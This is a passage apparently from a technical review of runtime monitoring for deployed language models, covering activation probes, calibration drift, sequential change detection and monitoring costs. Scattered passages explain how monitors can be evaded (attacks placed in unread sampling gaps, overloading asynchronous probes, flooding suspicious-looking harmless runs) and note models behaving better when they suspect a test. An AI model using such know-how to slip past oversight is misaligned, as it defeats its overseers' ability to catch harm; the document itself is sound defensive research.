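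AUROC was also a poor guide to choosing a probe. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by how much of the 256 tokens before a loop each flagged. This ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking by AUROC on the validation data, compared with 0.94 for a ranking by warnings measured directly on the validation data.

On two sources of prompts that the probes had not seen in training, fewer than 1% of healthy responses triggered an alarm, but early warning was less robust. The share of alarms that came before the loop fell from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The early alarms on Apertus and Llama may also partly reflect response length, because loops usually start after a healthy response would have ended.

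How much the delay matters depends on the failure. On Mistral, a typical loop runs for about 3,700 tokens, so an alarm 108 tokens after it starts still prevents nearly all the wasted tokens. If the failure is a single destructive step, such as deleting a database, any delay is too long. De Negri and colleagues suggest applying their method to harmful content but haven't done so.

Another experiment seems to suggest that a monitor could make its prediction almost immediately. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be wrong. The probe's AUROC was 0.787 when it read the activation after the first reasoning step, and 0.800 for the full solution. They describe the first-step result as 98% of full-trace performance.

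That figure comes from 89 solutions by one 3-billion-parameter model, and the first-step AUROC has a 95% interval of 0.634 to 0.840. Dividing one AUROC by another also makes the result look better than it is, since random guessing would score 63%. The full-solution probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.956 in an evaluation on 200 problems. If safe and unsafe scores followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.787 would catch about 30% of errors at a 5% false alarm rate, and one with 0.956 would catch about 78%. Stopping after the first step could therefore lose most of the probe's ability to catch errors.

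The early signal also varies between models. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the difference between the average probe scores of wrong and correct solutions was greatest at the first step. For a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the difference grew from 0.11 at the first step to 0.38 later on, so deciding early would miss most of the evidence.

A first-step probe may be detecting hard problems as well as wrong solutions. Yuan and colleagues found that wrong solutions scored higher than correct ones to the same problem, so difficulty can't fully explain the scores. But when they used the probe to choose the best of 12 solutions to each problem, accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The probe was evidently much better at distinguishing between problems than between correct and wrong solutions to the same problem.

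### Truncated polynomial classifiers

A monitor can also stop partway through processing a single activation. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a classifier that starts as a linear probe and adds more terms only when it is uncertain. It averages a prompt's activations into one list of numbers, z. The second term uses products of pairs of these numbers, the third uses products of three, and so on up to five, so the classifier can respond to combinations that a linear probe can't detect. The total is

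s = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5, r runs from 1 to 64, and training sets the weights w, λ and u. Oldfield and colleagues train one term at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed, so the classifier gives a usable score wherever it stops.

After each term, the classifier converts the total into a score, as a linear probe does, and stops if the score is at most τ or at least 1 − τ. In the linear probe example at the start, the first activation, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), had a linear total of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. With τ = 0.1, this score falls between the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, so the classifier computes the second term. Suppose that term has a single component with u = (1, 0, 1) and λ = 0.4. Then u·z is 2.5, and the term adds 0.4 × 2.5² = 2.5, bringing the total to 3.0. The score rises to 0.95, so the classifier stops and labels the activation harmful. The example's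 other activation scored 0.94 and would have needed only the linear part.

On Gemma 3 27B, the linear part has 5,377 parameters and the full classifier has 1,381,889. Oldfield and colleagues measured computation by the average number of parameters used per prompt. Early exit often matched the full classifier's accuracy with only slightly more computation than the linear probe. This requires nearly all prompts to stop after the linear part, because each extra term has 64 times as many parameters. If 1% of prompts went through all five terms, the average would be 3.6 times that of the linear probe, but a seventieth of the full classifier's.

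The full classifier was moderately better than the linear probe. Its F1 score on the main test set was 88.5, compared with 86.9 for the probe. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, while the probe flagged 12.5%. The classifier also caught slightly more of the toxic prompts.

The absolute savings are tiny, however. The full five-term classifier performs about 1.4 million multiplications once per prompt, while a model with 27 billion parameters performs roughly 27 billion per token. Running the full classifier on every prompt would therefore add less than 0.01% to the computation. The same design would save much more if the last stage were a language model, an extension Oldfield and colleagues suggest.

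The early exit has no statistical guarantee. The cut-off τ limits how uncertain the classifier may be when it stops, but not how often it is wrong. The scores were reasonably accurate as probabilities on average, but even perfectly accurate probabilities wouldn't limit the miss rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and all 1,000 score 0.02. Those scores are exactly right as probabilities, yet the classifier immediately clears every prompt and misses all 20 harmful ones, a miss rate of 100%.

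To add a guarantee without changing the classifier, operators could fix τ and calibrate an alarm threshold on the scores at which the classifier stops. Oldfield and colleagues instead used a fixed threshold of 0.5.

### When calibration cases differ from real traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how the false alarm rate changes when new cases come from a different population than the calibration set. They set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat. The linear probe's false alarm rate was 12.4–19.8% on ToxicChat, depending on the model, and 15–26% on WildChat. With 200 calibration prompts, chance could raise the rate to about 9%, which is too low to explain these results. The probe had also trained on other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which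 may have lowered its scores on the calibration prompts.

Recalibrating the threshold on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% or below, but it also reduced the probe's average power from 77–95% to 40–71%. Much of the apparent power had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

A calibration run with no false alarms gives no protection against such a change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a monitor based on text similarity that raised no false alarms in 192 calibration cases for either of two models. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate should have been below about 1.6%. On new task templates and source formats, the rate was 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other.

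Often, the scores still separate safe from unsafe cases and only the threshold is wrong. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Its scores for normal inputs differed between conversation, mathematics, code and summaries, but triggered inputs had lower average scores than normal ones in all four. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic fixes this kind of problem.

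Changing a probe's threshold doesn't help if its ranking fails. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs only to recognise an agent's incorrect tool calls. On Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was 0.695 in ordinary conditions and about the same or slightly higher under two kinds of attack. Under a third, which they call system override, it fell to 0.431, so the probe tended to score correct calls as more suspicious than incorrect ones. The model's uncertainty about the tokens it wrote still gave an AUROC of 0.758.

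Replacing the model can cause either problem. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, made probes portable by describing each activation by its angles to the activations of a shared set of examples. On average, probes moved to another model kept at least 85% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5, the score for random guessing. Some transfers failed even though a new probe could find the same information in the new model's activations. Even when a moved probe still ranks examples well, its old threshold may not give the promised false alarm rate.

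Operators can largely avoid the mismatch for false alarms by calibrating on recent traffic. If one run in 10,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains 0.1 unsafe runs on average, so they can treat the whole sample as safe. They can also check the threshold without labels, because almost every alarm is false. If a monitor with a 5% limit flags 60 of the next 500 runs instead of about 25, the calibration no longer holds. The main risk is that attackers could send many harmless but suspicious-looking runs to raise the threshold.

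Calibrating for misses is harder than for false alarms. Real unsafe runs are rare, so operators have to use staged ones, and a model may suspect that it is being tested. A probe trained on staged harm and ordinary safe traffic could then learn to detect the suspicion instead of the harm. It would perform very well in tests but miss harm in deployment, where the suspicion is absent. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, operators will also collect fewer unsafe runs, and those may be unusual.

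The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models suggest that monitoring is getting harder in general. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models are losing several of the properties that monitors depend on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties are disappearing faster than the institute's researchers expected.

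To check whether a probe detects the model's suspicion of a test rather than harm, operators can include harmless staged runs in the calibration set. If these score almost as high as the harmful staged runs, the probe is probably responding to the test. Operators can also compare scores on harmful runs in which the model wrote that it suspected a test with scores on those in which it didn't, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

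## Experiments on streams whose behaviour changes

A confidence sequence narrows around a fixed quantity, such as the share of harmful exchanges in a finished log, but in live traffic that share can change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a deployed system can drift in its prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy. A monitor that stops after a clean record, however long, misses every later change.

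Most of the experiments below track the errors of image classifiers, question-answering models or loan models. Few use a network's internals, but the statistics work on any stream of numbers, including a probe's scores.

### What 10,000 clean exchanges prove

Suppose operators will tolerate harm in 0.1% of exchanges. They review 10,000 exchanges and find no harm, so by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that the harm rate was below 0.03%. Then a model update raises the rate to 1%. If the operators have stopped reviewing, they will miss about 100 harmful exchanges in the next 10,000.

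Reviewing every exchange doesn't help much if the operators watch the long-run average. After 1,000 more exchanges, ten of them harmful, the average since launch is 10/11,000, or 0.09%. That is within the 0.1% limit, although the current rate is ten times that limit. The average passes the limit about 1,100 exchanges after the update. If the clean record had been 100,000 exchanges long, passing it would have taken about 11,000 exchanges.

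A gambler who bets on a harm rate of 1% against 0.1% has a similar problem. The gambler loses 0.9% of the money on each clean exchange and multiplies it by ten on each harmful one. After 10,000 clean exchanges, the starting dollar is down to about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ dollars. The gambler then needs about 6,400 exchanges at the new harm rate to get back to one dollar, and another 330 to reach $100 and trigger an alarm.

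Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, note that a deployed model needs no monitoring if its data cannot drift. But the absence of problems so far isn't evidence that nothing can change. Users' behaviour can change even if operators keep the model's weights fixed. Customers who reach a model over the internet may not even know whether the weights are the same as last week, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detecting such changes as a statistical testing problem.

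### Restarting the bet

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) addresses this by having a new gambler start betting with one dollar at every exchange. Gamblers who entered long before the update have lost nearly everything, but the one who enters just after it starts with a full dollar. The Shiryaev–Roberts version raises an alarm when the gamblers' total money reaches a threshold, and the CUSUM version raises one when the richest gambler's money reaches a threshold.

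The monitor doesn't have to track each gambler. If L is the multiplier for the latest exchange, then

new total = L × (old total + 1),

new maximum = L × max(old maximum, 1).

Until the stream's behaviour changes, the bets are fair at best, so the total grows on average by no more than the dollar each new gambler brings. On average, then, at least 100,000 gamblers must enter before the total reaches $100,000. In general, a threshold of 1/α gives a mean time to a false alarm of at least 1/α exchanges. The same threshold works for CUSUM, which tracks only the richest gambler, because that gambler never has more than the total.

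This guarantee is weaker than Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A restarted monitor can keep raising false alarms for as long as it runs, and the threshold limits only how often. At a million exchanges a day, a mean of 100,000 exchanges between false alarms would allow an average of ten a day.

In return, the delay no longer depends on the length of the clean record. As with a single bet, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average evidence per exchange. That average is 0.0141 after the update, so with a threshold of 100,000, CUSUM takes about 11.5/0.0141, or 820 exchanges, to raise an alarm. About eight of those exchanges are harmful. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 160 exchanges.

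Operators can still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by giving later gamblers smaller stakes, so that the stakes total at most one dollar. Shin and colleagues point out that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. If gambler j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars and the limit on the chance of a false alarm is 1%, the delay is about 1,600 exchanges after 10,000 clean exchanges, and about 2,300 after a million.

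A single agent run can also change partway through. In the earlier example, the probe fires on 2% of safe steps and 20% of unsafe ones. The total money averages at most $50 at the end of a safe 50-step run, so a threshold of $5,000 limits the false alarm rate to 1% per run. CUSUM restarts, so earlier safe steps don't delay detection, but at this threshold it still takes about 29 steps to detect a change, which is too slow for an agent that turns harmful at step 40. A probe that fired on 80% of unsafe steps would need only about four.

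### Reading less without stopping

Operators may want to read less of the traffic while it looks clean. Suppose they read a random fraction f of the exchanges and want a mean of at least A exchanges between false alarms. The monitor makes about fA readings in that time, so its threshold can be fA. If each reading provides evidence D on average after the change, each exchange provides fD. The expected delay is therefore about

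ln(fA) / (fD).

For the model update, with D = 0.0141 and A = 100,000, this gives:

| Share of exchanges read | Delay in exchanges | Harmful exchanges before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 820 | 8 |
| 10% | 6,500 | 65 |
| 1% | 49,000 | 490 |
| 0% | no alarm | no limit |

The delay grows almost in proportion to the saving, but a monitor can do better by choosing when to read. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) modifies CUSUM to skip observations only while nothing looks suspicious. The modified algorithm, DE-CuSum, tracks the logarithm of the richest gambler's money. When a reading takes this total below zero, the monitor skips observations, adding a small constant for each one, until the total is back at zero. A limit on how far the total can fall also limits the length of any gap.

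In the example, a clean reading lowers the logarithm by 0.009. With a constant slightly above 0.001, the monitor skips nine exchanges after each clean reading, so it reads a tenth of clean traffic. A harmful exchange raises the logarithm by 2.3, and the monitor then reads every exchange until it raises an alarm or has seen about 250 clean ones. It detects the update after about 1,800 exchanges, compared with 6,500 when the same share is read at random.

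Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that for any fixed limit on the share of observations read, the detection delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become very rare. Their simulations showed a large advantage over skipping observations at random. They assumed that the distributions before and after the change are known. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) relaxed this assumption for the distribution after the change, provided that one of the possible distributions is, in a precise sense, the hardest to detect.

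This method would work on scores from a probe or a verifier. But the monitor detects a change in the traffic, and nine out of ten harmful exchanges go unread until there are signs of one. An attacker who worked out the schedule could also send harmful requests in the gaps. Reading one exchange at a random position in each group of ten would make the gaps harder to predict.

### The corrupted image stream

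Shihab and Habib tested whether a monitor can tolerate constant checking and still detect a real failure. They trained a small image classifier on 20,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats, deer and ships. The classifier was weak, with an error rate of 38.5%. They then gave it a stream of 20,000 images and added gradually increasing noise to the second half, which raised the error rate to 77.8%.

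The two monitors tracked the error rate for each class and could raise an alarm about any class at any time. One used ordinary confidence intervals, and the other used the wider intervals described earlier, which account for many signals and repeated checks, with a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Monitor | Runs with a false alarm before the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intervals | 200 of 200 | Median first false alarm at about step 318 |
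| Corrected intervals | 0 of 200 | Detected the noise in 200 of 200 runs, with a median delay of 7,156 steps |

The ordinary monitor was useless, although this was the hardest version of the test, in which an analyst always inspects the worst-looking class. The corrected monitor was reliable but slow, and its median alarm came when the noise had reached about 70% of its final strength. Since each class makes up a tenth of the stream, 7,156 steps contain only about 716 images of the class that triggered the alarm.

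Some of the delay is unavoidable because the noise starts at zero. The corrected intervals add more delay because they are centred on each class's average since the start of the stream, in which about 1,000 clean images per class dilute the new errors. A restarted monitor should be faster, but Shihab and Habib didn't include one in this comparison.

The experiment used every image's correct label and no activations. Operators could run the same test without labels by tracking how often each of ten sparse-autoencoder features exceeds a threshold. However, the corrected intervals assume normally distributed data. With 100 classes and yes-or-no errors at a rate of 10%, all the intervals held in only 87.9% of simulations, compared with 99.9% for normal data. Averaging the errors in batches largely fixed this in a ten-class test. Data from rare features are even further from normal, so they would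 need larger batches or a method designed for yes-or-no data, such as betting.

### Mortgages and a changing slope

Real streams also change in ways that don't matter. When interest rates fall, many homeowners refinance, and a model of early repayment will predict too few repayments, though it may still rank the loans as well as before. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, built a monitor that separates changes in the number of repayments from changes in how well the model ranks loans. It takes the number of repayments each month as given and tests only which loans were repaid early.

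The monitor tests a slope, which is 1 if a loan with twice the predicted odds of early repayment really has twice the odds, and 0 if the predictions are useless. Xu followed two models on Freddie Mac mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025, one frozen in 2015 and one retrained every January. For each model, Xu placed a single bet at the start that the slope was below 0.646, and neither bet reached the alarm threshold of $20.

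A second rule starts a new confidence sequence every month and raises an alarm when no single slope lies within all of them. It signalled a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018 and, in a supplementary run, a rise in the retrained model's slope in August 2019. The two rules don't contradict each other, because the frozen model's slope over the whole period was 0.760, well above 0.646, and the single bet was not designed to detect the change that the restarted rule found.

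Nobody knows whether these alarms were correct. They came in months 28 and 44, and the rule guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of only 20 months. Simulations with a constant slope on the same loans give more reason to trust the alarms, since only 1.6% of runs for the frozen model and 4.1% for the retrained one produced an alarm. But the direction of the second alarm is doubtful, because the fitted slopes were on average slightly lower after August 2019 than before.

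A method that ignores irrelevant changes also takes longer to detect relevant ones. In a simulation where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, a restarted version of the single bet took a median of 45 months to detect the change. A simpler CUSUM took 16 months, but it also raised alarms in 81% of simulations in which only the overall repayment rate had changed substantially.

The same kind of irrelevant change can occur with a probe. Its alarm count may jump because more customers are doing legitimate security work, while its scores still separate harmful from harmless runs as well as before. Xu's method could distinguish this from a failing probe, but only with labels showing which runs were harmful. Operators may never get those labels, whereas mortgage companies eventually learn which loans were repaid early.

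### When to buy a label

Ginart and colleagues proved that a policy which saves money by waiting for an anomaly in the inputs before buying expert labels has no useful worst-case guarantee if any drift is possible. A model's accuracy can collapse without any visible change in its inputs, either because the inputs have too many dimensions for a small sample to reveal the change, or because the correct answers have changed while the inputs haven't.

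The MLDemon policy never stops requesting labels. It computes an anomaly score for each input, ranks it against all earlier scores, and requests labels more often when the rank is high. The labelling budget sets the maximum rate, and the error ε that operators can tolerate sets the minimum. If accuracy can change by at most Δ per exchange, it may have moved by as much as kΔ after k exchanges without a label. To keep this change within ε, the gap between labels can't exceed ε/Δ exchanges, even if the last estimate was perfect. If operators only need to know whether accuracy is above some threshold, the gap can be longer while accuracy is far from that threshold.

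Ginart and colleagues compared MLDemon with labelling on a fixed schedule and with labelling only after an anomaly. The eight streams included spam emails in chronological order, weather forecasts and a face-recognition test in which more and more people wore masks. Overall, MLDemon had the best trade-off between the number of labels and the error of its accuracy estimates. Labelling only after an anomaly usually beat the fixed schedule but was sometimes much worse.

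The face-recognition test computed its anomaly score from the network's internal representation of each face. A language-model monitor could similarly use activations to decide which exchanges to send to a human reviewer. However, the guarantee depends on a limit to how fast accuracy can change. Such a limit is plausible for weather or spam trends, but an attacker who finds a new jailbreak can change the traffic suddenly.

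### A few labels and many cheap scores

Prediction-powered inference, which uses a few true labels to correct the average of a predictor's labels, also works on a stream. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, used one true label and 15 predicted ones at every step. They computed an anytime-valid lower bound on the model's average error rate since launch, and raised an alarm when this bound exceeded a tolerance plus an upper bound on the original error rate. The false alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the predictor is.

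This extends a labels-only monitor from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which was designed to ignore changes that don't make the model worse. The extra predictions helped moderately:

| Test | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with added predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
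| Small language model answering questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

Better predictors sped up detection more. In the question-answering test, the alarm came at step 450 on average with predictions from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with predictions from a model with 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues measured these delays under a lenient standard, generally allowing a 25% chance of a false alarm.

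As in the 10,000-exchange example, averaging since launch delays detection more when the change comes later. The harder questions started at step 200, and the average error passed the limit 80 steps later. If they had started at step 2,000, the average would have taken about 800 steps to pass it. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting deterioration, but a monitor for sudden harm should restart the average.

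*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the statistics library glide, simulates an assistant that has 100 conversations a week, 20 of which humans review for false statements. The operators set a limit of 30% on the rate of false statements. When the rate held steady at 28%, computing a new interval every week gave false alarms in 4 of 50 weeks, while an anytime-valid monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the rate began climbing after week 15 and passed the limit in week 18. The average since launch passed the limit in week 25, and the anytime-valid monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%.

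An activation probe could make the low-compute predictions, and a human or a strong verifier could provide the labels. This setup would suit common failures such as false statements. For a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, however, 20 random reviews a week would find about one case every ten years, which is far too few to estimate how many the probe misses.

### Detecting change in learned representations

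The experiment closest to live monitoring of internals used embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a whole text or image. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect changes nobody had anticipated. At each step, their program estimates when the stream changed and trains a classifier to distinguish items before that point from later ones. It then bets that the next item will look like the later ones, and compares the result with the classifier's average score on 30 items collected before monitoring began.

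The program may change its bet any number of times, provided it never uses the 30 calibration items to choose a bet. The guarantee on the mean time to a false alarm is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, but 30 items were enough in the experiments. On restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes, the adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure of change.

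The clinical notes came from an AI system that drafts them for doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. Zhou and colleagues built streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that used embeddings detected the change fastest. Another version, in which a language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the notes, was slower, but its questions showed that the new drafts were shorter and better organised. Many of the doctors considered the update an improvement, so it would have been wrong to treat the alarm as a warning of harm, even though it correctly signalled a change.

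Those embeddings describe the deployed system's input or output text, not its activations. Other researchers have measured changes inside language models, mostly by comparing versions of a model instead of monitoring live traffic. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compared 23 pairs of models before and after training to follow instructions. Its measure of internal change was the first to detect drift in 73% of the pairs, while a standard measure was never first. Storing a model's weights at lower precision also changed its internals slightly, so operators would need to allow for changes caused by harmless maintenance.

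Monitoring a model's internals may not give an earlier warning than testing its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks how far a model's activations move along directions associated with particular traits during further training. The monitor distinguished harmful from harmless training data almost perfectly, including kinds of data it hadn't seen before. But it detected significant drift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably worse.

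After any real change, operators also have to check whether the monitor's threshold still holds. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* warns that old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt. For the 1% limit in the earlier calibration example, rebuilding the guarantee requires at least 299 new safe runs. Until operators have collected them, any early-stopping rule that relies on the old threshold also has no guarantee.

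## Deployed systems: what monitoring costs and where stopping would save

A stopping rule that needs recalibrating after every change is worth having only if it saves a lot of computation. It can save at most the computation the monitor uses when it reads everything. Several developers have published figures for this, usually as a share of inference cost, the cost of running the monitored model for its users.

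### From 25% to about 1%

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used separate language models to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to inference cost. They tested alternatives that reuse the monitored model's own computations. A copy of the model's last layer, retrained to recognise prompts about biological weapons, did slightly better than a separate classifier that adds 25%, and a linear probe did about as well as one that adds 2%. Anthropic keeps the true costs confidential, but the researchers used illustrative figures of 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probe.

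Both also worked well as the first stage of a cascade. When the second stage was a classifier as large as the monitored model, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything, with little loss of performance. None of the test attacks targeted these particular classifiers, though, so real attackers might do better.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a production version, Constitutional Classifiers++, and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared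 with 23.7% for the first version. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller model's computation.

The new system uses about an eighth of the computation of the earlier two-stage cascade. The first stage of the older cascade was a language model that used about a third as much computation as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, the older cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The new system replaces the first-stage model with a probe, which uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the new total is about 0.055 units. Replacing the first stage reduced computation by a factor of 4.3, and passing on less traffic reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

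The system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. Roughly a factor of three of that reduction came from a more efficient second-stage classifier, not from skipping checks.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the first version to 0.05%. The drop is smaller when measured against the paper's own implementation of the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The two-stage cascade that the probe replaced refused 0.036%, so the probe made the system use much less compute but did not make it less likely to refuse than the cascade.

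### Probes at Google and Rakuten

Google's probes read only the user's input. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers of similar accuracy. They also tested a cascade with two thresholds, much like Wald's test. The cascade clears a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, raises an alarm if it is above the upper one, and sends the prompt to a language model if the score is in between.

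The cascade had its lowest error when it passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, it had a lower error than Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The thresholds minimise a weighted average of the two kinds of error on validation data, but they don't guarantee a limit on either.

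The cascade still depends on the probe. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them on its own, and Flash missed 21%. Training a probe directly on long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that a cascade beat either of its parts at a fixed amount of computation, but their rule for choosing cases wouldn't suit deployed systems where harm is rare. They sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to the more compute-intensive check. This made sense in their tests because half the cases were high-stakes, so the probe was least certain near the median. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is ordinary, and the rule would spend the extra computation on exchanges like it.

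The Japanese company Rakuten uses probes to find names, addresses and other personal information in messages to its AI agents. In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the probes read sparse-autoencoder features from a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes every message. This was 10 to 500 times cheaper than using large language models with comparable accuracy. The first check adds computation here, because the small model runs only for monitoring. Early stopping still wouldn't help, since the system has to label every token to remove the personal ones.

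### When reading everything stops being cheap

One probe on one layer adds almost no delay. Gao measured the delay from capturing a layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter model, and detected none for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight.

In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran a thousand probes at once alongside the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. When the probes read one layer at the last token, every type added little overhead. When they read all 42 layers at every token, small neural networks and sparse-autoencoder probes reduced the server's token throughput to 66–81% of normal. Serving the same traffic would then take 23–52% more hardware, which is at least as much overhead as running a separate classifier.

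Better engineering reduced this overhead more than reading only some of the tokens. Spanioli and David's own probes combine a few sparse-autoencoder features with simple logical rules, such as "feature A appeared anywhere and feature B did not". The server computes only the features that some rule needs, once for all the probes. With these probes, the server kept 97–98% of its normal speed while reading every layer and token. With ordinary linear probes, it kept 95–96% when it processed each layer as it ran instead of storing all the activations first. The experiment measured speed with partly synthetic probes, so it doesn't establish that a thousand useful monitors would be equally accurate.

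Some monitors skip activations without anyone planning it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that runs probes on live traffic in two ways. An inline probe makes the model wait, so it can halt the answer almost immediately. The delay per token is roughly the number of activations the probe reads multiplied by the time needed to copy and score each one. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but if it falls behind, the software discards the oldest queued activations by default.

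Dropping activations amounts to sampling the tokens, but the sample isn't random because the losses come when the server is busiest. A probe that keeps up with only half the tokens could easily miss an attack that shows at a single token, and an attacker might overload the probe on purpose. If the monitor uses the highest score, its false alarm rate would look fine while its miss rate rose. Khatri's software counts the dropped activations, and operators should treat that count as a safety measurement.

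### A cost model

With human review and storage added to the earlier formula for a cascade, the cost per exchange is

c₁ + f·c₂ + h·r + s,

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, f the share of exchanges passed on, c₂ the cost of the second check, h the share that people review, r the cost of one review, and s the cost of storage.

This estimate assumes a probe that adds 0.1% to inference compute, a second check that adds 25% when it runs, and the 5.5% escalation rate of Constitutional Classifiers++. On average, the second check then adds 0.055 × 25% = 1.4%, and the two checks together add about 1.5%, close to Anthropic's own figure. If a stopping rule let the second check finish halfway through every exchange it runs on, it would save 0.7% of inference compute. Stopping the probe early would save at most 0.1%.

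For a company that spends $1 billion a year on inference, 0.7% is $7 million, so the saving has some value. But the second check is used on the most suspicious exchanges, where extra misses are least acceptable. A better probe that sent half as many exchanges to the second check would save just as much.

Storage needs depend on how much data operators keep. In Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, engineers collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, for 3 billion tokens of text. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Each machine had eight graphics processors and handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines needed six hours. A simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware.

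Those six hours amount to 480 processor-hours. Assuming a processor-hour costs $3 and storing a terabyte for a month costs $20, collecting the activations costs about $1,400 and keeping them costs $660 a month. After a little over two months, storing them has cost more than collecting them again would. Operators who expect to query old activations only a few times a year would do better to keep the text and the exact model instead.

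Human review is harder to price. Gao notes that those experiments did not measure the costs of human review or of blocking an agent's actions, and the $0.42 per false alarm in Munigety's example is an assumption. Human review can still easily become the largest cost. Suppose an operator handles a million exchanges a day at one cent each, and people review the 0.05% that the system flags. Review costs $210 a day at $0.42 each, already more than the $138 for the second-stage classifier, and $2,500 a day at $5 each.

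### Readings that nobody can run on everything

Turning activations into text takes far more compute than any of these automated checks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Anthropic has used it in audits before release, including those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied how much of this work auditors can skip. They generated a description for every token in four collections of transcripts, producing 4.7 million descriptions that averaged about 130 tokens each. A language model then judged whether each description mentioned the threat under investigation. On three of the collections, describing 5% of the tokens kept 95.8% of the success rate of describing them all,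 where success means getting a description that mentions the threat.

The best guide to which tokens to describe was usually the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message, the model's reply or the formatting between them. Structure generally worked better than measures of the model's uncertainty, attention or activations, and using it doesn't require running the model. But within each collection, the threats always appear in the same part of the conversation. An attacker who knew the rule could put the attack somewhere else, so auditors should also describe some tokens chosen at random.

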